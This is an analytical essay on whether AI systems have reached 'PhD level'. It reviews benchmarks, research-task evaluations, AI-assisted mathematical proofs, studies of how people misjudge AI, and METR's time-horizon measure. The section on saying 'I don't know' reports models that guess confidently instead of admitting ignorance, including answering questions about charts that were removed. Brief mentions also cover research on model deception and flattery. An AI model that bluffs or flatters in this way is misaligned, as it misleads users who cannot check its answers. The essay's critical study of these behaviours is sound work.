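| Another jump as big as the one from preschooler to smart high schooler | Impossible to score |

The forecast about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the easiest to check. Experts in the relevant field score about 80%. In Epoch AI's data, scores rose from 47% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Aschenbrenner gave 60% for Claude 3 Opus because he used a result that counted the model's most common answer from 32 attempts at each question. Even benchmark scores depend on such choices of method, though readers can look them up.

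"Outpace college graduates" is harder to judge because he named no task. People cite GPT-5.4's result on GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations, in his favour. Expert graders thought the model's work was at least as good as an experienced professional's on 83% of the tasks. This is strong evidence about short, well-specified tasks, and the professionals have far more experience than a new graduate. But GDPval doesn't test whether a model can learn a company's habits or spend six months on one project.

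The forecast about AI research matters most to his argument, and the evidence on it is mixed. By July 2025, Amodei thought that Claude had helped write most of Anthropic's code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drew conclusions. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

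This is impressive evidence about choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and models seem much weaker at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. So models can do large parts of an AI researcher's job but probably not all of it yet. The forecast could still come true, since its deadline is the end of 2027.

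He was less clear about what would confirm his prediction about jobs. He wrote that models would be able to automate nearly all jobs that can be done remotely, but that society might be slow to let them. Employers still use people for most of this work. That alone doesn't refute him, because AI may be able to do a job before employers adopt it. He gave no test for telling whether a job hasn't been automated because AI can't do it or because employers haven't adopted it.

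### Right for the expected reasons?

Computing power grew roughly in line with his trend for at least the first year. By public estimates in mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 used about twice as much as the trend predicted, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic used a third to a half as much. Estimates of algorithmic progress were too imprecise to show whether it had kept to half an order of magnitude a year.

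According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024. Epoch notes that this was roughly when reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning got more emphasis. Aschenbrenner had listed both among the ways to unhobble models, but he left unhobbling out of his count of five orders of magnitude because he couldn't put it on the same scale. A good part of the progress therefore seems to have come from gains he could not quantify.

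That is to his credit, since he saw the change coming when many critics did not. But it weakens the claim that counting OOMs was enough, because someone who counted only computing power and ordinary algorithmic gains would have had no reason to expect progress to speed up in 2024.

Nobody can say whether the second jump has been as large as the first. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But it used the benchmarks that people cared about in each period, and a gain of 40 percentage points on one test can't be compared directly with 40 points on another. Epoch AI also points out that there is no single objective measure of long-term progress. If Aschenbrenner had defined "smart high schooler" and "PhD" as lists of tasks, people could now check whether models can do the tasks on the PhD list.

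Amodei made both kinds of forecast in a 2024 interview. He expected models to pass the highest professional level within a few years, and to go from about 50% to about 90% in another year on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. A year later, the best score was about 81% on the version that developers usually report. He was somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench, but we have no comparable way to measure how far off he was about PhD level.

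## What does "PhD-level" mean, and have AI systems reached it?

Murati, Altman and Amodei all talked about PhD level without saying what a model would have to do to reach it. A doctorate certifies several abilities, and someone who calls an AI system "PhD-level" may mean any of these:

- answering exam questions that PhD holders find hard
- following current research in a field
- doing a research task that someone else has defined
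- choosing a research problem and doing original work on it

A person with a new PhD in chemistry can usually do all four in chemistry, so an employer can learn a good deal from the degree. AI systems acquired these abilities at different times and are still much better at some than at others.

### From GPQA to GPT-5

Much of the talk of PhD-level AI goes back to GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. AI-Radar's *GPQA* describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Someone with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, wrote each question. A second expert tried it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web but not ask an LLM, and typically spent about half an hour on it.

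The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for people from other fields and 25% expected from guessing. A physicist with a search engine therefore did only slightly better than chance on hard chemistry questions. Nobody with a PhD has PhD-level knowledge in every field, so a model that matches the experts in all three sciences has broader knowledge than any of them.

Most of the claims about AI use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The human score to beat depends on who took the test and which questions they answered. The 81% in the table is from Rein and colleagues' paper introducing GPQA. The figure for OpenAI's recruits is from *Nature*, as quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

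| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People from other fields, with web access | Wider set | 34% |
| GPQA's experts | Wider set | 65% |
| GPQA's experts, ignoring mistakes they later recognised as clear | Wider set | 74% |
| GPQA's experts | Diamond | 81% |
| PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | just under 70% |
| OpenAI's o1 | Diamond | 77% |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced that o1 had exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on these questions. o1 had beaten the experts OpenAI recruited, but not GPQA's own experts. OpenAI's comparison is probably fairer, because Rein and colleagues mostly chose questions for the Diamond set that their experts had answered correctly, which raises those experts' score. But OpenAI did not say how many people it had recruited, how long they had or what they could look up.

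The average also hid big differences between subjects. o1 scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. Without expert scores for each subject, nobody could tell whether it had outscored the chemists.

OpenAI wrote that the result meant only that o1 was better than PhD holders at some problems they should be able to solve, not that it was "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

That caution was gone by August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, about four months before the date Murati had guessed for PhD-level ability. At the launch, Altman called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported 88.4% on GPQA for the strongest version, but GPQA covers only three sciences, so no score on it could show expertise in every area. The announcement used the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" in a passage about tone,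 which described making the model less flattering and more like a helpful friend.

Demis Hassabis called this kind of talk "nonsense" at a conference a month later. In *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, Tangermann quotes him as saying that today's systems "have some capabilities that are PhD level" but are not generally capable. He pointed out that chatbots still made simple mistakes in counting and high school mathematics, and he thought they lacked the great scientist's ability to spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, but his objection applied equally to his own company's models.

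### Exam questions

AI systems now score higher than PhD holders on exam questions. By July 2025, Grok 4 had scored 87% on GPQA Diamond, higher than every human score in the table. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists three models at about 95%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. According to labindex, a website about AI benchmarks, an Epoch AI analysis put the highest achievable score at about 95%, because 5 to 10% of the questions are faulty. A gap of one or two points between leading models therefore doesn't show that one is better.

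GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* dates its real saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that researchers can no longer make a lasting test from short written questions that experts can answer and a computer can easily grade. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

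Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of expertise, since laboratory scientists don't work from a list of possible answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has also compared them with PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and the best models scored higher. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models scored up to 90% higher than such experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This is a relative difference, so if the experts had scored 30%, the best model would have scored 57%.

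This is better evidence of useful expertise than GPQA, because troubleshooting is part of a scientist's job. But the models only gave written advice, and a PhD student in biology also has to pipette accurately and notice when a culture smells wrong.

### Following current research

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought that knowing facts was the wrong test, because people can look facts up. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, he proposed defining PhD-level intelligence as "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field."

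This is a much better definition than Altman's, because universities already have a way to test it. In many PhD programmes, candidates take an oral exam on a list of papers. Fortnow tried this on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network. One paper proved that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, so a student who had only memorised the conclusions would struggle to reconcile them. Both are correct, because the first is about listing places in order of distance, while the second is only about finding the distances.

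Fortnow found GPT-5's answers a little too technical but thought it would probably have passed. His readers raised two good objections. One was that the newer paper cites the older one, so the model may have found the explanation already written out. The other was that an oral exam works on people because they can't remember much that they don't understand. LLMs can remember a great deal, so the same performance is weaker evidence that they understand it.

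A physics experiment largely answers both objections. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 research calculations with unpublished answers. Many required a method from a particular paper, but with a change that made the published answer useless. One problem about black holes resembles a five-dimensional calculation in a 2020 paper, but uses four dimensions. Two of the weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong. The strongest models adapted the method, which is hard to do without understanding the paper in some useful sense.

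GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access. One problem uses notation that a human would have to look up in an earlier paper to understand the question.

By Fortnow's definition, AI has reached PhD level in theoretical physics and computer science, and probably in other fields where the important work is in written papers. His definition also includes talks. A model can read a transcript, but these tests did not check whether it could follow a speaker pointing at a blackboard.

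### Research tasks that someone else has set

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems for an average of about $2.30 each. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality much longer. The judges had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists checked, they found the errors in their own solutions.

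No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers ran each model only once, and some specialists had used AI to help work out the official answers, but neither caveat makes much difference to a score of 49 out of 50.

Supervisors often give calculations like these to graduate students starting research, so the calculations directly test one part of a PhD. Chandra and colleagues now advise against assigning them as a student's first original project. They also describe the problems as routine, calling them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher uses a known technique to extend a known result.

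Models with similar exam scores can also perform very differently on research tasks. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 91% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 87%, but on the research calculations they scored 98% and 54%. Someone who had seen only the exam results might have called both "PhD-level" and greatly overestimated how well DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would do on the research calculations.

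Unlike a calculation with one right answer, most research involves deciding what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal*, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The eight problems included choosing training data for a model. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so being a better programmer gave no advantage. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. The human experts had worked at places like Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They got paid time to read up on the subject beforehand, but were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

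At that efficiency, Claude needed about 43% as much computing as the experts to get an equally good result. The efficiency estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary.

The experts were still better at the important task of telling real improvements from random variation. The best of them first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

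The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. This suggests that a visible score helps a lot, although the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores, which gave them an advantage in the second comparison.

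Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check how original the solutions were. It found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 solutions by AI models, or in any of the human experts' solutions. In 40 hours of computing, good researchers mostly combine and adjust known methods.

Results on other well-defined tasks support the same conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The agents succeeded, and here too they could measure their progress on public benchmarks.

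AI has passed PhD level on research tasks that someone else has set, as long as the work is on a computer and the result is easy to check. There is much less evidence that it has done so on tasks that take months or have no obvious measure of success.

### Solving open problems

A doctoral thesis has to contain an original result, though not necessarily an important one. In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond this. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how this happened over six months. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, it released 706 results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced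 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs by different developers accepted the reasoning, so the proof is correct.

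It is less clear how much credit belongs to Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, which is a different question from whether the AI could do a PhD by itself.

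The October results are a better test of AI working alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Chandra and colleagues add that some people with no formal mathematical training have got AI agents to solve open problems. These people can't have contributed much mathematics.

But people had chosen the problems. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, while a PhD student often has to find a question that nobody has asked. A student also has to explain the result. Alpöge's proof came without a conventional paper, and Williams writes that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

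In theoretical physics, AI had made no comparable breakthrough by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues think this is because physicists spend much of their time turning vague questions into definite calculations. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is equally interesting, but in the group's experience AI agents are bad at this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person would find dull. The group presents these as impressions that other physicists may not share.

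### Choosing what to work on

Three groups have tried to measure this sort of judgment, which researchers call taste. All three tests are about AI research, and each has a serious weakness.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in *TASTE*, agreed with experts 60% of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better. The estimated figure for humans was 77%, and most other models did about as well as a coin toss. Baig and colleagues had experienced researchers rate proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then rate the proposals again. They then used the ratings that the researchers felt sure about to select 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. A more conventional estimate of the human figure was 83%, but it covered only 50 of those pairs.

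With so few pairs, Fable 5's true score could be ten points higher or lower, so it may have been guessing. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs were all among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. The researchers found some evidence that models did worse when both proposals answered the same question because they gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A developer could probably correct that. The test also assumes that the human researchers were right, since nobody carried out the proposals.

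In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. The models ranked their own ideas, and other AI agents then ran nearly all of the experiments. Judges rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. A model's favourite was the most valuable of its five ideas more often than a random choice would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that choosing the favourite was better than choosing the idea the model had written first.

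This result is useful because it separates having good ideas from knowing which ones are good. The models had plenty of worthwhile ideas. The main weakness is that the judges were also AI models, whose ratings of experiments are suspect if AI has poor taste in research.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI with whole research communities. They gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and measured how well the resulting proposals covered the ideas in papers that people published in 2026. The human baseline was how well those papers covered each other's ideas. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models reached 18% of that baseline. They often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same solutions.

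An original proposal would also fail to match any published paper. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts rate a sample without knowing who wrote each one, and the proposals that matched nothing were the weakest, which is a good answer to the objection. But human researchers talk to each other and read each other's drafts during the year, which makes their papers more alike, and the models had no access to those conversations or drafts. Several of the models were also small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 18% probably understates what the best models could do.

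None of these tests is conclusive alone, but together with the physicists' impressions, they make it likely that AI is still worse than a good researcher at choosing what to work on. It is harder to say whether AI is worse than a typical new PhD, because the safety researchers were experienced and many doctoral students work on a problem their supervisor chose.

### Saying "I don't know"

A competent expert says so when a question is beyond their knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in many professional fields that is listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, gave rates on the same test of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of the strongest models guess the most, so honesty about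 ignorance clearly doesn't rise with ability.

An invented example shows why this matters. One model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly, and declines the others. Of its 877 answers, 177 are wrong, or about one in five. Another model answers only 500 correctly but 4% of the rest wrongly, so 20 of its 520 answers are wrong, or one in 26. The first model gives many more correct answers, but a user who can't check them may be better off with the second.

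The first model's "hallucination rate" is 59% by this method but would be under 18% as a share of all the questions, so published rates are hard to compare. OpenAI changed its own figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model (Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

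Developers can reduce guessing. For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI removed the pictures from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. But we can't say whether 9% or 59% is PhD-level without knowing how often PhD holders bluff on the same questions.

### Has AI reached PhD level?

| Meaning of "PhD-level" | Position in December 2026 |
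|---|---|
| Answers exam questions that PhD holders find hard | Passed |
| Follows current research | Passed for written papers, at least in physics and computer science |
| Does a research task that someone else has set | Passed for computer-based tasks with a clear measure of success, unproven for long or vague ones |
| Solves an open problem | Far beyond the level in mathematics, no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics |
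| Chooses a good problem | Probably below experienced researchers |
| Is an expert in anything | Nothing to test |

Altman's "expert in anything" claim can't be tested because he gave no list of areas and no PhD holder is an expert in all of them. A failure in one area doesn't refute the claim, since a defender can always say that a human expert would sometimes fail there too.

Several sceptical claims from 2025 are now out of date. In September 2025, Fortnow wrote that he had not got any LLM to make real progress on an open question, though he added "yet", and that he had seen few examples from anyone else. Eight months later, OpenAI's model settled the unit distance conjecture, and in September 2026, Computational Complexity (2026) called the Navier–Stokes solution "an incredible accomplishment".

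*GPT-5*, an August 2025 article from the University of Edinburgh, suggested that developers might not be able to improve LLMs much further. LLMs have improved greatly since then. The article also criticized GPT-5 for being unable to learn from its own experience. That criticism has held up better, because a model's connections still don't change after training.

Tangermann quoted Andreas Vlachos, a Cambridge professor, who saw a basic mismatch between training a model to predict the next word and wanting it to reason. Models first trained that way have since come to do a great deal of reasoning, partly because developers added reinforcement learning. They have solved famous problems in mathematics despite any such mismatch.

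Hassabis's summary is still accurate, although the list of PhD-level capabilities is now much longer and some are well above that level. It is still unclear whether AI systems can find a pattern in one subject and use it in another, which he specifically doubted. In March 2026, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Mathematicians now have a proof, but they must understand it before they can say whether Claude found such a connection.

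## Why do these comparisons persist, and what could replace them?

People keep comparing AI systems to cats, high schoolers and PhDs, partly because they judge machines much as they judge each other. These comparisons are a poor guide to what the systems can do.

### What people expect of a machine that solves hard problems

Someone who can solve an olympiad problem can almost certainly add fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about AI. They describe this habit, human projection, with a simple formula:

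perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who treats the AI exactly like a person. Suppose 90% of people get a problem wrong, but the AI gets it wrong only 20% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would expect the AI to get it wrong 55% of the time.

The experiments used 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Adults recruited online answered 67% correctly on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so the number of people who got a question wrong did not predict whether ChatGPT would.

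The researchers asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered certain questions correctly. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But participants expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so they overrated ChatGPT on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the questions got harder.

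Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one other question. A success raised their expectations more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The effect was about twice as strong for successes as for failures. A company that announces an olympiad medal therefore gives people the kind of evidence that impresses them most, even if a medal is weak evidence of how well the AI would do the tasks they have in mind.

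In a further experiment, people had to decide whether to give problems to an AI or to a human. The AI got 66% right on both the easier and the harder set, while humans got 78% right on the easier set and 23% on the harder one, so the best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants practised on 60 problems, seeing each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final decision about ten problems of each kind.

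Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and half with a nameless "black box". Of those working with Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice. With the black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% made the best choice. Making an AI seem like a person apparently made people more likely to expect it to have a person's pattern of strengths.

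The mistake did fairly little harm here. Giving the AI every problem would produce an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using only humans. These results also come from fewer than 60 people per group. In an earlier and larger sample, fewer people again gave the black box every problem, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had not realised which problems were hard for people. They told the second sample that one set was grade-school level and the other high-school level. School levels are a sensible way to describe problems to people who have been to school, but they cause trouble when used to describe the AI.

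The last experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks from answers that people have already checked, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful answers and then two useless ones. Some participants saw useless answers that a person might give after misunderstanding the question, such as an explanation of where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The others saw stranger answers, such as a recommendation for a brand of baby food.

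Other parents had rated the understandable and strange mistakes as equally useless, yet the strange ones reduced trust in Dewey 75% more. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (roughly fifteen people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly six) went on to use it. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them must have misjudged it.

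### Do people always generalise this way?

A model can become better and yet less useful if people misjudge where it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two models that do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all of calculus, and will get more wrong answers than someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic.

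To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments covering 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They might generalise from chemistry to metabolism, but not from a television sitcom to arithmetic. So ordinary people don't assume that an LLM has the same level of ability in every subject, although Altman's phrase "PhD-level expert in anything" implies that it does.

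Vafa and colleagues then compared such expectations with the results of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if a user was willing to rely on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, and worst if the user required 99% confidence. But at the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers had estimated people's expectations with a program trained on the survey. The result is therefore weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, though it does show that a model can improve a lot without becoming easier to predict.

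An experiment at Microsoft Research found less sign of projection in people's behavior. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew a new diagram correctly.

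More errors led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the difference between average bids after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents) was not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it may have missed a small effect. However, errors on easy diagrams significantly lowered what people said they expected of AI in general.

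The two sets of experiments are compatible if people project mainly when they have little other information. Ten diagrams of increasing complexity form an obvious pattern. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know exactly what calculators can do, even though calculators are nothing like people. Chatbots' abilities follow no such obvious pattern, and a phrase like "high-school level" suggests a false one.

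### Who gains from a level

Companies have a financial incentive to compare their products with qualified people. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was considering charging $20,000 a month for agents that could do PhD-level research, and $2,000 a month for agents aimed at well-paid office workers. A price of $240,000 a year seems less excessive to a buyer who compares it with a scientist's salary than to one who compares it with the price of other software.

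A flattering description can make people think less of a product once they use it. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford had 260 people talk to a chatbot that a person was secretly operating. The researchers described the chatbot with different metaphors, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. People given a metaphor that suggested little competence rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. But in a separate study, people choosing which chatbot to try were more attracted to those that sounded competent. A company that mainly needs new customers therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

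*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) likewise found that people's ratings of chatbots depended more on what they had expected than on how well the chatbots performed. If so, customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a company's label is accurate.

Sceptics benefit from the comparisons too. LeCun's remarks about cats were memorable partly because they made a grand claim sound silly in a few words, which a list of failed benchmarks can't do. The remarks also put the burden of proof on the other side, since nobody can quickly show that a chatbot is smarter than a cat. The opposite verdicts "PhD-level" and "not even a cat" both encourage the audience to picture intelligence as a single scale and argue about where the machine falls on it.

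Journalists need phrases that readers already understand, and most readers know roughly what a PhD is but have never heard of "GPQA Diamond". A reporter who quotes a chief executive's claim is also reporting accurately, even if the claim is too vague to check. Headlines can also distort an accurate technical phrase, as in 2009, when IBM's "cat-scale" simulation was reported as a simulation of a cat's brain.

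The public's own metaphors are more varied. Beginning in 2023, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 of them from a representative sample of Americans and sorted them into twenty common types. The study's title, *From Tools to Thieves*, names two of these types, and neither places AI at a level of ability, as "child" or "PhD" does. Over a year, the metaphors became about a third more human-like. The metaphors people chose helped predict whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it, though they left most of the variation unexplained.

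None of these incentives makes a comparison false. It is also hard to tell how much of the usage they explain, since people with nothing to sell make the same comparisons.

### What the comparisons do well

Level comparisons are quick, easy to remember and sometimes accurate enough. A teacher deciding whether to set essays as homework needs to know that a chatbot can write about as well as a good high school student. A table of benchmark scores would be less useful. The comparison works because the task and the group of people are both clear, and the teacher needs only a rough answer.

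These comparisons can also give a fair idea of change within one field. Describing the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as "preschooler to smart high schooler" made it sound more orderly than it was, but a reader who knew nothing about AI would have learned that the models' writing had improved enormously in four years. That reader would have learned less from being told that the computing power used for training had increased several thousandfold.

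People are sometimes right to expect AI to find the same things hard that humans do. People and LLMs partly agree about which exam questions are hard, so a model that does well on university questions usually does well on school ones. The strongest argument for the comparisons, though, is that nobody has a unit for measuring general ability. Researchers have proposed several replacements, but each replaces some of the assumptions behind a single ranking with others.

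### Tasks measured in human time

METR's time horizon is probably the best known. It rates a task by how long a skilled person needs, and an AI by the length of task it can do with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
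2. Pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Have the AI attempt each task six times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, with t in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. That AI would succeed on only 29% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 25 minutes.

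GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. The early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of long enough tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the test with longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year.

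A forecast of a time horizon can clearly turn out wrong, and we can measure by how much, which we can't do for a forecast of "PhD level". In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

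The horizon is based on the assumption that software tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is true on average, but the relationship is loose. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although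 both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR recruited better people for harder tasks, which the analyst could not check.

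Even this careful measure becomes a level comparison in headlines. A one-week horizon means that an AI is as likely to fail as to succeed on week-long tasks, not that it can "finish a week's worth of human work". The tasks are also tidy ones that someone new to a project could do. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

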